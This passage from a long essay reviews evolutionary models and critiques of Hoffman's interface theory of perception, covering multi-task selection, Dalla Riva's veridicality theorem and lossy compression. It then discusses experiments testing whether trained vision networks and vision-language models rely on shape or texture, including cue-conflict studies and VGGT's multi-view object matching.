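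Hoffman's group answer that evolution has an abstract core, Universal Darwinism. Selection occurs whenever things vary, some variants do better than others, and the successful ones persist, whether those things are organisms, tunes or something nobody has conceived of. DNA and animals aren't part of this core, so the group can drop them from their theory and keep the mathematics.

Bagwell thinks this reply leads to a fatal dilemma. One difficulty is that the abstract core contains no information about payoffs. Hoffman and colleagues say that payoffs often peak at a middle quantity because animals need the right amount of water and salt, but physiologists discovered this by observing animals, water and salt. If the theory includes those observations, it relies on perception for knowledge of the world. If it leaves them out, it has only the assumption that every payoff function is equally likely,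 which nothing in the abstract core supports.

A second reply is that the argument isn't self-defeating if it only borrows an opponent's premises to show that they don't lead where the opponent thinks. The abstract of the published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), argues this way. It assumes that perception involves inference to states of the objective world, and concludes that a strategy which makes no such inference does better. However, this kind of argument can show only that evolution fails to guarantee accurate perception. Hoffman and colleagues want the stronger conclusion that our perceptions are almost certainly not accurate, and for that they have to accept the biology themselves.

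In their 2015 reply to critics, Hoffman and colleagues also cite evidence from physics. They say the interface theory predicts that no physical object has a definite position or spin when nobody observes it, and that every relevant quantum experiment has matched this prediction. They are thinking mainly of tests of Bell's theorem, which rule out theories in which particles have predetermined results for every measurement and influence one another no faster than light. The tests still allow particles to have definite positions. In David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, particles always have them and affect one another instantly at a distance. Even if electrons lacked definite positions, that would tell us little about whether a chair has a shape. The physicists' results also depend on perception, as biologists' results do, because they had to look at their instruments to get them.

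## Evolutionary models in which accuracy wins

The models in which accuracy loses give an animal only one task. The can-collecting robots, for example, only collect cans, and the value of five cans never changes. Other researchers also assume that selection rewards only fitness, but they give the animal several goals or a goal that changes. In many of their models, selection favours the more accurate perceiver.

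### Too little or too much

Dalla Riva traces one early objection to the psychologist Barton Anderson. Both too little and too much salt harm an animal, which Hoffman and colleagues take as a reason for perception to follow payoffs. Anderson drew the opposite conclusion, because an animal that perceived only payoffs would find a food with far too little salt and one with far too much equally bad. It would know that something was wrong, but not whether to look for salt or for fresh water. To correct the imbalance, it has to perceive how much salt there is, even though its preference should peak at a middle amount.

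Hoffman's group could reply that payoffs depend on the animal's condition as well as on the food. A salt-starved animal could taste salt as good and an animal with too much could taste it as bad, so each would respond correctly without perceiving any amounts. Rats deprived of salt drink brine they normally refuse. But this reply works only if the taste changes with the animal's needs. If the brine tastes the same and the rat merely wants it more, Anderson is right about the taste.

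In the Psychonomic Society commentary that accuses the interface theory of solipsism, John Hummel objects that the simulations let the percept determine the action, whereas most animals can learn how to act on what they see. Suppose the best amount of some resource is 50 units today and 75 tomorrow. An animal that sees amounts in order can learn to choose 75 over 25 tomorrow. An animal whose percepts are tuned to today's payoffs can't learn this, because 75 and 25 are equally far from today's best amount and so look the same to it.

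Hummel also thinks the original comparison was unfair. In Hoffman and colleagues' example with four colours, the boundary between the order-preserving animal's two middle colours falls at the best amount, so the animal can't identify that amount by either colour. Moving the boundaries by half a band would remove much of this disadvantage. Hummel did not run the game with these changes, but the argument is convincing as long as payoffs change faster than the senses can evolve.

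### One way of seeing, many goals

Someone looking at a branch may want firewood, a weapon or a walking stick, but the branch looks the same whatever the goal. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, argue that the combination of changing goals and fixed percepts defeats the interface theory. An animal with only one goal could get by with a single way of seeing tuned to that goal's payoffs, and an animal whose percepts changed with its goals could have a different interface for each. They conclude that an animal with many goals and only one way of seeing needs accurate percepts to serve them all.

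Psychologists call the second fact cognitive impenetrability, meaning that what people want or know does not alter what they see. Berke and colleagues cite the Müller-Lyer lines, which still look unequal to someone who has measured them. They also discuss a report that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. The effect vanished when experimenters gave people a different explanation for the backpack, so it probably came from people guessing what the experimenters wanted. Many psychologists dispute impenetrability, and Berke and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on it. Long experience can affect what people see, as when a grey banana looks slightly yellow, but their argument requires only that the banana look the same to someone who wants to eat it as to someone who wants to throw it.

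They tested the idea in a world much like that of the can robots, with 11 amounts of a resource, two colours and therefore 2,048 ways of seeing. A way of seeing counts as veridical if a single boundary separates the colours, so that all the reds are smaller than all the greens or the reverse. Only 22 of the 2,048 qualify. (Berke and colleagues say 24, which counts all-red and all-green twice.)

Each run began with 1,000 agents that had random ways of seeing. In each of 100 rounds, the program drew a payoff function from a set and offered between 2 and 11 amounts. The agent worked out which colour had the higher average payoff under that function and took an amount of that colour. Agents then had offspring in proportion to their total payoffs, and each of the 11 colour assignments had a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping. This continued for 1,500 generations. The experimenters discarded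 payoff functions that rose or fell steadily, because these automatically make payoff-tuned percepts accurate.

With one payoff function, a veridical way of seeing was the most common at the end of only 8 per cent of 1,000 runs, which reproduces the interface theorists' result. That share rose to 12 per cent with 5 functions, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. With 2,000 functions, 82 per cent of all the agents divided the amounts nearly evenly, with five amounts in one colour and six in the other.

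The need for hundreds of tasks weakens the case for veridical perception less than it might seem, because many randomly drawn payoff functions resemble one another. In a second set of simulations, agents faced only two functions. When these were almost identical, payoff-tuned perception won 90 per cent of the time. Veridical perception won 91 per cent of the time when the functions overlapped by about half, and every time when they hardly overlapped.

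The two-function result is less impressive than it seems. Two payoff functions with single peaks can avoid overlapping only if one favours small amounts and the other favours large ones. A single boundary then separates the amounts that are good for each task, so tuning to payoffs produces the "accurate" colours, just as it would with a steady payoff. The result with 2,000 functions is stronger because their peaks fall all along the scale.

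Both results depend on neighbouring amounts having similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues accept that if payoffs varied randomly from one amount to the next, selection would favour no particular way of grouping the amounts, but they reply that perceiving a quantity would then be pointless. Hoffman's group assumes no such similarity, because it counts all payoff functions as equally likely.

### What an animal with many tasks must tell apart

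In 2012, Hoffman and Singh considered animals with several payoff functions. They saw no principled reason why more functions should make perception more accurate, and said the question would stay open until someone produced a detailed mathematical model. Dalla Riva supplied one in March 2026.

In the theory, the world has a finite number of states, each with some probability. A task assigns every state a number, such as the payoff of acting on it. Each task also has a weight, because some tasks come up more often or have larger consequences. The animal uses the same encoding for every task, but what it does with a percept may vary.

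For each task, the animal uses its percept to estimate the value of the current state. If several states share a percept, its best estimate is their average value, weighted by their probabilities. Its risk is its squared error, averaged over all states and tasks. A risk of zero means that the animal can always work out the exact value from its percept.

The theory then defines a distance between any two states, which measures how much the difference between them matters:

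σ²(*w*₁, *w*₂) = E[(*f*(*w*₁) − *f*(*w*₂))²]

Here *f*(*w*) is the value of state *w* for task *f*, and E is the weighted average over tasks. The distance is zero if the two states have the same value for every task with nonzero weight, and positive otherwise.

In the robot example, when the only task is collecting cans, a square with four cans and a square with six are both worth 9 points, so the distance between them is zero. The same is true of every other pair that adds up to ten, such as three and seven or zero and ten. If the robot has to unload cans half the time instead, and a square is then worth 10 points minus the number of cans already there, four cans are worth 6 points for unloading and six are worth 4. The distance between them is now half of 0² plus half of 2², which is 2. Between an empty square and a full one, it is 50.

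An encoding merges two states when it gives them the same percept. Dalla Riva proves that the risk of an encoding is a weighted sum of the distances between merged states, with positive weights. The risk is therefore zero if and only if every merged pair has a distance of zero, in which case the encoding is ecologically veridical. For the robot with two tasks, an encoding is ecologically veridical only if it gives each of the 11 quantities a different percept. If the robot instead merges every pair of quantities with equal collecting payoffs, its risk is zero for collecting and 10 for unloading. Ignoring the percept and always guessing the average also has a risk of 10, so the robot's percepts are useless for unloading.

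An animal can meet the condition only if it has enough percepts. The two-task robot needs 11, and with fewer it has to use the same percept for states it needs to tell apart. The best encoding then groups states to minimize total risk, which keeps fine distinctions for the tasks with the most weight. Dalla Riva gives the example of a bird of prey that sees movement in great detail but texture poorly, which is not a defect because hunting dominates its life.

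The interface result is the case with a single task. The robot that only collects cans needs six percepts, one for each level of payoff, and loses nothing by merging four cans with six. A robot that sees all 11 quantities also has zero risk, so the two tie. The payoff-tuned robot wins only if the model adds something else, such as a penalty for extra percepts or a limit on their number. In Mark and colleagues' three-colour game, Truth likewise lost its advantage only when the fitness penalty for information was large enough.

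The theorem assumes a fixed encoding, and Dalla Riva says the whole argument depends on this. An animal that could change its encoding instantly and without penalty for each new task would face one task at a time, and an encoding tuned to payoffs would serve each one perfectly. If attention partly changes the encoding, the animal needs fewer distinctions than with a fixed one, but still more than for a single task. The theorem describes the best encoding however it arose, so it also applies to a neural network trained on several tasks.

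### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem requires percepts to distinguish states but not to resemble anything. Suppose a robot has 11 colours and assigns them at random to the 11 quantities. No two quantities look the same, so the robot's risk is zero and Dalla Riva counts it as fully veridical. But the colours don't follow the order of the quantities, so the robot would fail Hoffman and colleagues' test for critical realism. Berke and colleagues' winners have two colours that follow the order, so they pass Hoffman's test, but they fail Dalla Riva's because they merge many quantities that some task distinguishes.

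Hoffman's group could therefore accept the theorem in full. A computer desktop can have a different icon for every file, and the icons still look nothing like what is inside the machine. Dalla Riva says that selection across many tasks restores the structure the tasks require, but in the model this structure is only a division of states into groups.

The lottery robot is also unlikely because it has to learn the value of each colour separately for each new task, since it can't infer one colour's value from another's. A robot with ordered colours can try three quantities and guess the rest. The animals in Dalla Riva's model don't need order because they always know the best estimate for every percept and task, but Hummel's animal has to learn it, and order helps. The case for percepts that preserve the structure of the world therefore rests more on learning and smoothly varying payoffs than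 on the theorem.

Dalla Riva's simulations also show that selection for accuracy can be weak. Populations of 500 with 11 states and 11 percepts evolved for 5,000 generations. When the tasks made every pair of states about equally different, some 63 per cent of the population ended up with a separate percept for every state. A random encoding has about one chance in 7,000 of doing this. When the closest pair was about a fifth as far apart, the figure fell to 17 per cent, and for tasks like those of Berke and colleagues it was near zero. Adding more tasks of the same kind made little difference.

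Mutation keeps disrupting encodings, and selection corrects only the errors that reduce fitness enough. An animal that can't distinguish two states loses little if they have nearly the same payoffs in every task. The populations with the least accurate perception had the lowest average risk, because their mistakes did so little harm. An organism can therefore do well at all its tasks without distinguishing all the relevant states.

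### Four states and three questions

A smaller example shows what each part of the argument contributes. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, studied a world with four equally common states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. The three tasks are to name the first digit, to name the second, and to say whether the digits differ. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. They listed every possible encoding and every possible rule for answering.

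The table gives the scores for five encodings when the animal uses the best answering rule for each task.

| What the encoding keeps | Percepts | Bits | First digit | Second digit | Do they differ? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The first digit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Whether the state is 00 | 2 | 0.81 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| The first digit, and the second if the first is 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 5/6 |
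| Everything | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an animal only ever had to name the first digit, an encoding that kept only that digit would work perfectly, and distinguishing every state would bring no further benefit. Over all three tasks, that encoding averages 2/3, while full discrimination scores 1 on each. Every pair of states differs on two of the three tasks, so the distance between any two states is 2/3. Merging any states therefore carries some risk, as Dalla Riva's theorem requires.

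The middle rows cover an animal with only two percepts. Keeping the first digit preserves more information about the world than picking out 00, but scores lower on average. Picking out 00 isn't specialized for any one task and preserves neither digit, so it is hard to call it the more accurate encoding, although it works better for an animal that faces varied tasks.

The scores also depend on letting the answering rule change with the task. In their own average over several tasks, Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues hold the rule fixed, so an animal responds to a given percept the same way in every task. Then even an animal that sees everything can average only 3/4, because the three tasks call for different answers to the same state. An animal that sees only whether the state is 00, and answers 0 if it is and 1 otherwise, also averages 3/4. The fixed rule turns the three tasks into a single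 task with averaged payoffs, which removes the advantage of seeing more, so Hummel was right that separating percept from action makes a large difference.

Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues also checked every case in which one encoding keeps all the distinctions of another and adds some. With the best answering rule, the finer encoding scored higher on a single task in 90 of 135 comparisons and the same in the other 45. It never scored lower because an animal can ignore a distinction it doesn't need. A simpler encoding can therefore do better than a richer one only if the richer one takes more resources or lacks a distinction that the simpler one keeps.

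### Signals that are useful only together

In the third task, knowing only one digit gives no information about whether the two differ, but knowing both gives the answer. In 2019, the philosopher Manolo Martínez used cases of this form to argue against the interface theory.

Suppose that red berries are nourishing in dry weather and poisonous in wet weather, that green berries are the other way round, and that all four combinations are equally common. Neither colour nor weather alone carries any information about a berry's payoff, so an eye tuned to payoff would respond the same way to every berry. The animal can tell which berries to eat only if its eye registers the colour, its skin registers the damp, and a later process combines the two. To serve fitness, each sense has to carry information about the world that is not, on its own, information about fitness.

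This argument works even for an animal with one task, so it doesn't depend on Berke and colleagues' many goals. But it shows only that the early stages of perception have to track the world, and leaves open whether the percept does. Once the animal has combined the signals, it could keep the judgement of "good" or "bad" and discard the colour. If what it consciously sees comes after that point, it may see only "good" or "bad".

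### When the surroundings change

Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception*, give the example of sparrows that eat worms. A sparrow whose sight is tuned to payoff sees a patch with a certain number of worms as ideal. Then a mutation that makes worms smaller spreads, because sparrows eat the biggest ones first. The payoff-tuned sparrow still sees the same number of worms as ideal and goes hungry, while a sparrow that sees both the number and size of the worms can move to a better patch.

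Their first model has two resources whose amounts, *x* and *y*, rise and fall over time. The true payoff is *x* + *y* − *xy*/*I*, where *I* is a constant. The interface species always expects the payoff that was correct at the start. The accurate species sees *x* and *y* and adds them, which leaves out the last term. If *I* is 100 and both resources start at 10, the true payoff is 19. The interface species gets this exactly right and the accurate species expects 20. When both resources have fallen to 5, the true payoff is 9.75. The accurate species now expects 10 and the interface species still expects 19. (Angelucci and colleagues say the accurate species is closer at every later time, but just after the start the interface species still is.)

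The outcome follows almost entirely from how they define the interface species. That species can't detect that anything has changed, whereas Hoffman's payoffs depend on the current state of the world. A species that perceived the current payoff directly would beat both species in the model. The model does show that an encoding fitted to old payoffs becomes misleading, which matters if the environment changes faster than genes can.

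The second model asks how much an organism should know when knowledge has a price. There are *N* relevant features, and the organism tracks *K* of them. In each generation, *f* harmful changes occur, each does damage *w* if the organism misses it, and tracking *K* features costs *Kc*/(*N* − *K*), which rises steeply as *K* approaches *N*. The population lasts longest when

*K* = *N*(1 − √(*c*/(*fw*)))

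If *c* and *w* are equal, a species that faces one harmful change per generation should track nothing. With 4 changes it should track half the features, and with 100, 90 per cent. Angelucci and colleagues regard the models as sketches, and this one leaves out beneficial changes and new mutations. In this model, accuracy means how many features an organism tracks, and it gives no advantage in stable surroundings. According to Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues, Mattes revisited environmental change in 2026, using code and data from Berke and colleagues.

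### The price of telling things apart

Dalla Riva's theory specifies which states an animal with a given number of percepts should merge, but not how many percepts it should have. *The evolution of lossy compression* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2015) treats perception as a trade-off between mistakes and the memory needed to avoid them. Mistaking a tiger for a bush does great harm, while mistaking a tiger for a lion does little, since the right response to both is to run. Marzen and DeDeo ask how many bits an organism needs to keep the average harm from its mistakes below a chosen level.

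Whether an organism needs more bits of perception as its world gains more states depends on the loss from the least harmful mistake. If the organism can tolerate an average loss greater than this, the number of bits it needs levels off, because new states keep appearing that it can safely confuse with old ones. In one example, where the losses from mistakes follow an exponential distribution, 6.6 bits, or about 100 percepts, are enough to keep the average loss below about 1 per cent of the loss from guessing in a world of any size.

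An organism that must make fewer mistakes than this needs more information as the number of states in the world grows. To keep its average penalty at half that of the least harmful mistake, it needs at least half a bit more each time the number of states doubles. Marzen and DeDeo conclude that as the world grows more complex, evolution should drive organisms to the boundary between the two conditions, where they are just able to make the finest distinctions that matter. They call this poised perception.

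This is a compromise between the two sides. Organisms near the boundary tell apart nearly everything that matters to them, in line with Dalla Riva's theorem. But the main model assigns random penalties for confusing states, regardless of how physically alike the states are, so the states an organism merges may have nothing in common except that confusing them is harmless. This is close to what Hoffman's group means by an interface. If similar things usually have similar consequences, the merged states would tend to be similar too, and the percepts would be a coarse but orderly picture of the world.

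### Moving through space

Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues that the interface theorists modeled the wrong kind of decision. In the Fitness-Beats-Truth model, an animal picks one of a few territories. This choice involves so little information that the animal can make it well with a simple shortcut and doesn't need a model of the world. Walking, grasping, throwing and dodging require long sequences of finely graded movements that depend on where things are. Worden thinks that no shortcut could work for all of these actions and that an animal needs an accurate internal model of the space around it.

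He wrote a program that builds such a model for a bee. Each sighting of a flower gives only its direction. When the bee flies 10 centimetres sideways, a flower a metre away shifts by about 6 degrees and one two metres away by about 3. The bee can combine several sightings to work out how far away each flower is by assuming that most things stay still while it moves. A second version does the same for a bat, using echoes. The program also uses the model to detect which things are really moving.

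Worden thinks evolution must have brought animals close to the best possible spatial model, since moving well matters at every moment. But in his own program, the model works well only if the animal remembers positions precisely, and the errors he expects if neurons store positions in their firing rates degrade it badly. To save his hypothesis, he proposes that a wave in the brain stores the positions instead. This is speculative, and without it the program is evidence that animals' spatial models are less accurate than he supposes.

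The argument from movement also doesn't rule out all distortions. Anna, the viewer who sees everything compressed in depth by 15 per cent, could still grasp a cup at the first attempt if she had learned to reach slightly beyond where it appears to be. Worden says that any geometric distortion would make grasping worse, but this is true only if the movements don't compensate. Selection for skilled movement requires the model to contain the right information about space. It favours an undistorted model only to the extent that compensation takes substantial resources or is slow to learn.

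### Whether accuracy is what perception is for

Philosophers have a related dispute about biological functions. On a common account, a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that explains why it spread. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it kept animals alive. Peter Graham argues that perception has the function of representing the surroundings accurately and reliably, because that is how it helped our ancestors survive.

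Tyler Burge denies this in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He sees a "root mismatch" between error in a representation and failure in a biological function, because functions concern practical benefit, which is different from accuracy. A deer that takes every rustle for a wolf will usually be wrong and may outlive its calmer neighbours. Its perception would then serve its biological function while representing the world falsely.

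Graham can answer that pumping blood isn't the same as surviving either, but it is still what hearts are for. Whether accuracy is what perception is for, in the same way, depends on whether it explains why a perceptual system spread. The models suggest that it does in some cases and not in others. Accuracy doesn't explain the success of the robot that sees 2 to 8 cans as green. Its colours spread because they sorted good squares from bad. When one encoding has to serve many tasks, the distinctions it draws between states of the world do explain why it spread.

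Berke and colleagues' argument also applies to the deer, which could either see a wolf at every rustle or hear an ambiguous rustle and run anyway. If running were its only use for the sound, both would work equally well. But the rustle might also come from its fawn or another deer, and a deer that always sees a wolf can't respond to these. A deer with several goals does better to perceive accurately and respond cautiously. This partly supports Graham's view of animals with varied lives. However, the lottery robot's percepts also explain its success, and it is unclear in what sense they are accurate. At most, the theorem supports the claim that perception has the function of distinguishing relevant states, which is a weaker function than the one Graham has in mind.

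### Whether shape has a special place

None of these models includes agents that perceive shape. Berke and colleagues' agents perceive amounts of one resource, and Angelucci and colleagues' organisms track amounts or unnamed features. Dalla Riva, Marzen and DeDeo, and Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues all model abstract states. Worden comes closest, since he lists recognising shapes and grasping objects among the tasks that need an accurate model, but his program treats each flower as a single point and calculates its location.

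One could apply Dalla Riva's theory to shape by letting the states be three boxes: the 10 by 10 by 20 centimetre carton, a half-size copy of it, and a squatter box of 12 by 12 by 14 centimetres. The tasks are to slide a box lengthwise onto a shelf 18 centimetres deep, fill it with rice, and stand it on end without it falling over.

| Box (cm) | Fits the shelf? | Holds | Topples when tilted by |
|---|---|---|---|
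| 10 × 10 × 20 | No | 2.0 litres | 27° |
| 5 × 5 × 10 | Yes | 0.25 litres | 27° |
| 12 × 12 × 14 | Yes | 2.0 litres | 41° |

The shelf separates the first box from the other two, the rice separates the second, and toppling separates the third. An animal that perceived only shape would confuse the first two boxes, which have the same shape, and would fail at the shelf and the rice. If it perceived only volume, it would confuse the first and third, and would fail at the shelf and at standing them up. An ecologically veridical encoding therefore needs both shape and size. Selection for many tasks supports the claim that people see shape accurately about as much as the claim that they see size accurately, and it counts against the idea that shape is the only property they see accurately.

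Shape might still be special because it is easier to recover from images. All these models allow an encoding to be any rule that links states to percepts, as if the animal had direct access to the world. Real eyes receive images, and the first two boxes cast identical images if the smaller one is half as far away. An eye with only the image could not tell them apart, however strongly selection favoured doing so, but it might use symmetry to recover their proportions. Testing whether evolution would favour shape over other properties would require a model that combines many tasks with the geometry of images and reduces the animal's fitness for each additional cue it uses.

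## Tests of whether trained vision models see shape

A trained vision network has to work from images, as an eye does, and its makers know exactly what task they trained it for. Networks can therefore help determine whether learning from images leads a system to use shape, a question the evolutionary models left open.

A network is a long calculation that uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the colours of an image's pixels into a score for each possible label. In the most familiar kind of training, a program feeds the network a labelled photograph, such as one of a cat, and adjusts every weight slightly to raise the score for "cat". The program repeats this many times over the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The procedure does not specify which features to use, so the network can come to rely on any feature that goes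 with the label, such as a cat's fur or its outline.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) measured how well such local features work for labelling photographs, using networks that can only add up evidence from small patches of the image. With patches 9 pixels wide, the right label was among the network's top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93 per cent for ResNet-50, an ordinary network of the same family. A patch that small can show a bit of fur or wood grain but not the outline of a chair. Like the robot that only collects cans, a network that only labels photographs can do well while discarding much of the structure of the world.

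### A cat in elephant skin

Shape and texture nearly always agree in photographs, so accuracy on photographs can't show which of them a network uses. Geirhos and colleagues separated the two with a method from psychology called cue conflict. They made 1,280 images with a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. Each image had the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant.

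People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96 per cent matched the shape, a percentage researchers call shape bias. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22 per cent, and three other networks had between 17 and 43 per cent.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a new ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. This network had the same design but a shape bias of 81 per cent, so the earlier network's low score came from what it had learned from ordinary photographs, not from an inability to use shape.

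### How training changed the scores

The table gives shape bias for people and for networks trained in different ways.

| Who or what chose | Choices that followed shape |
|---|---|
| Adults | 96% |
| Children aged 4 to 6 | 88% |
| ResNet-50, trained on photographs | 22% |
| ResNet-50, trained on repainted photographs | 81% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | about 60% |
| Vision-language models of 2023–24 | 53–74% |
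| ResNet-50, trained on images that sharpen with "age" | 90% |

Vision-language models are chatbots that accept images. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found that most followed shape more often than CLIP, the network many of them use to process images. One model's shape score ranged only from 49 to 72 per cent when the question was worded to favour texture or shape. According to the same paper, classifiers built from image generators had already reached human levels, an exception to the gap between people and machines. Language also helps when it guides the training of an image classifier, according to *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026).

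The last row of the table comes from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. Babies are poor at seeing fine detail, contrast and colour, and all three abilities improve over years. Lu and colleagues altered the training images to follow this development from birth to the age of 25, which raised a network's shape bias from 34 to 90 per cent. A milder version reached 70 per cent and labelled ordinary photographs slightly better than the unaltered network. In a smaller experiment, simulating the development of contrast alone gave 73 per cent, and sharpness alone gave 41 per cent. Low-contrast detail is mostly texture, so removing it early in training makes the network learn mainly from large outlines.

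More recent tests use different images from the original ones. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, compared people with open models as recent as Qwen3.8 on seven other conflicts, two of which bear on shape. In one, coarse detail came from one picture and fine detail from another. People chose the coarse picture 80 per cent of the time, while four representative models chose it between 42 and 60 per cent of the time. The other conflict treated each image as a sum of waves. One picture supplied the strength of each wave and the other its position, which determines where the edges fall. The four models chose the picture that supplied the positions more than 99 per cent of the time, and people chose it 97 per cent of the time. These models clearly use the layout of edges, but they give more weight to fine detail than people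 do.

Another approach is to remove the texture. *BareBones* (2026) compares how often models gave the exact name of a pictured subject in full colour and as a black silhouette. GPT-4.1 fell from 79 to 49 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78 to 23, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 65 to 53. *BareBones* attributes the drops to dependence on texture. But a silhouette also lacks shading and all contours inside the outline, which carry information about shape. No model could name 137 of 200 bird species from their silhouettes, a result that is even harder to interpret because few people could name them either.

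### What the cue-conflict test measures

There are three criticisms of the original test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the shape bias percentage does not show how well a network uses either cue. A network that gets the shape right on 8 per cent of images and the texture right on 2 per cent has the same shape bias as one that manages 80 and 20. The test also considers only 16 categories, so a network whose first guess among 1,000 labels was "rabbit" may get credit for "cat". Finally, people often disagreed about which texture an image showed, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) notes that the repainting carried over colour and pieces of outline along with the texture.

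Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the old test from images that show shape or texture clearly and separately, and scored networks by how high the correct label ranked among all the labels. ResNet-50's texture preference was 77 per cent on the old test and 49 per cent on the new one, which is no preference. So the most famous result about networks and texture depends a good deal on how the experimenters made the images.

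A high score can also mislead. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing background texture from the images raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as retraining on repainted photographs did. The ordinary networks were unchanged, so their ability to represent shape can't have improved.

Lu and colleagues found something similar with pictures of scenes whose parts form a hidden shape, such as city buildings that make the outline of a teapot. A network trained on repainted photographs identified the hidden shape 14 per cent of the time, slightly less often than two versions of CLIP. Their own network identified it 36 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o and 21 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

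Even a perfect cue-conflict test would measure only whether a network uses shape to assign labels. The network can do that by telling the categories apart, and a cat squashed by 15 per cent still looks more like a cat than a clock. The test therefore can't show whether the network represents metric or only affine shape, or a solid object or only a flat outline. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) makes the related point that most tests have used the outer contour and neglected shading and inner contours. Texture can also be a cue to shape, because the way it compresses with distance shows how a surface slants. The title of *Anchored, Not Graded: Vision-Language Models Fail at Slant-from-Texture Perception* (2026) indicates that vision-language models are poor at judging slant this way.

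The network DINOv2 reliably favours shape over texture on Kim and colleagues' test, but it does far worse than people at recognising a solid object from a new direction.

### Learning from several views

Bonnen and colleagues measured that second ability with sets of three images. Two show the same object from different directions, and the observer has to pick out the third, which shows a different object. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials online. The objects included chairs, cars and lamps, as well as invented forms with no name.

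VGGT, the network that matched people, was trained on sets of images taken from different places in the same scene. It learned to predict where each camera had been and how far away each visible point was. Children get comparable information from having two eyes and moving around. VGGT is a transformer, a general-purpose design that divides an image into patches and lets every patch influence every other. It has no built-in assumptions about objects or rules of geometry.

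Bonnen and colleagues did not train VGGT on the odd-one-out task, so they needed another way to get an answer from it. For each pixel, VGGT gives a depth and also a confidence, a number that determines how heavily an error in that depth will count. Leaving out a term that compares neighbouring pixels, the penalty during training is

*c* × *e* − α log *c*

where *e* is the size of the error, *c* is the confidence and α is a constant. A high confidence multiplies the error, but the second term makes a low confidence expensive too. The penalty is lowest when *c* = α/*e*, so halving the typical error doubles the best confidence. Training therefore teaches the network to give high confidence where it can work out the depth.

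A second image of a chair helps determine the depths in the first only if both show the same chair. Bonnen and colleagues used this to find the odd one out among three images. They gave VGGT the images in pairs and chose the image whose pairs had the lowest confidence.

On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference small enough to be chance. DINOv2, which VGGT uses as its first stage, scored 28.5. In a choice among three images, where guessing is right a third of the time, these scores correspond to about 89 per cent correct for VGGT, 86 for people and 52 for DINOv2.

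The comparison with DINOv2 is not quite equal because Bonnen and colleagues gave DINOv2 each image separately and compared the activations, whereas they gave VGGT two images at once. But VGGT's activations also became more alike for matching objects, and less alike for different ones, in its later layers. Training on several views evidently added something that DINOv2 lacks.

The trials that were hard for VGGT were also hard for people. Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into 30 groups by how clearly VGGT's confidence separated the odd object from the other two. People were right 63 per cent of the time in the group with the least separation and 92.5 per cent in the group with the most. The researchers also compared people's reaction times with the earliest of the network's 24 layers at which the right answer appeared and then stayed. People took about 3.2 seconds on trials that VGGT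 solved in early layers and 4.2 seconds on those it solved in late layers, and their reaction times rose by roughly 31 milliseconds per layer.

The correlations behind these results, 0.83 for accuracy and 0.80 for reaction time, are high partly because they use group averages, which smooth out the variation between trials. After allowing for the network's confidence, the correlation between layer and reaction time was 0.16, which is statistically significant but accounts for less than 3 per cent of the remaining variation. Bonnen and colleagues accept that people and VGGT may have the same difficulties but use different methods. People move their eyes from image to image over several seconds, while the network processes all the images in one pass.

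### Whether symmetry has to be built in

VGGT reaches human accuracy without the built-in assumptions, such as symmetry, that Pizlo attributes to human vision. This is the strongest evidence so far against the claim that such assumptions must be innate, although it shows only that a system can perform this well without them, not how human infants develop.

VGGT could still be using symmetry. Chairs, cars and buildings are largely symmetrical, and a network that has to predict the depth of half-hidden objects could learn that their two sides match. If Pizlo is right that there is only one way to see accurately in three dimensions, VGGT must have learned something like his constraints. An experimenter could test this by running the odd-one-out task with symmetrical objects and with equally complex asymmetrical ones. Pizlo's theory predicts that people will do much worse on the asymmetrical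 objects. If VGGT did equally well on both, it would be solving the task in a different way.

Pizlo can also reply that the task suits a system without built-in symmetry. His models work from a single image, but here the observer gets two real views of the same rigid object, which can determine its shape whether or not it is symmetrical. He would count this as symmetry in his broad sense, so VGGT's success is compatible with his broad claim and does not test his narrower claim about single images.

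Training on several views is not enough by itself. Of the four networks trained this way that Bonnen and colleagues tested, only VGGT reached the human level. VGGT learned from more direct depth information than a child's two eyes supply, and from camera positions in a fixed frame of reference, whereas a child senses its own movement.

### From colour to shape

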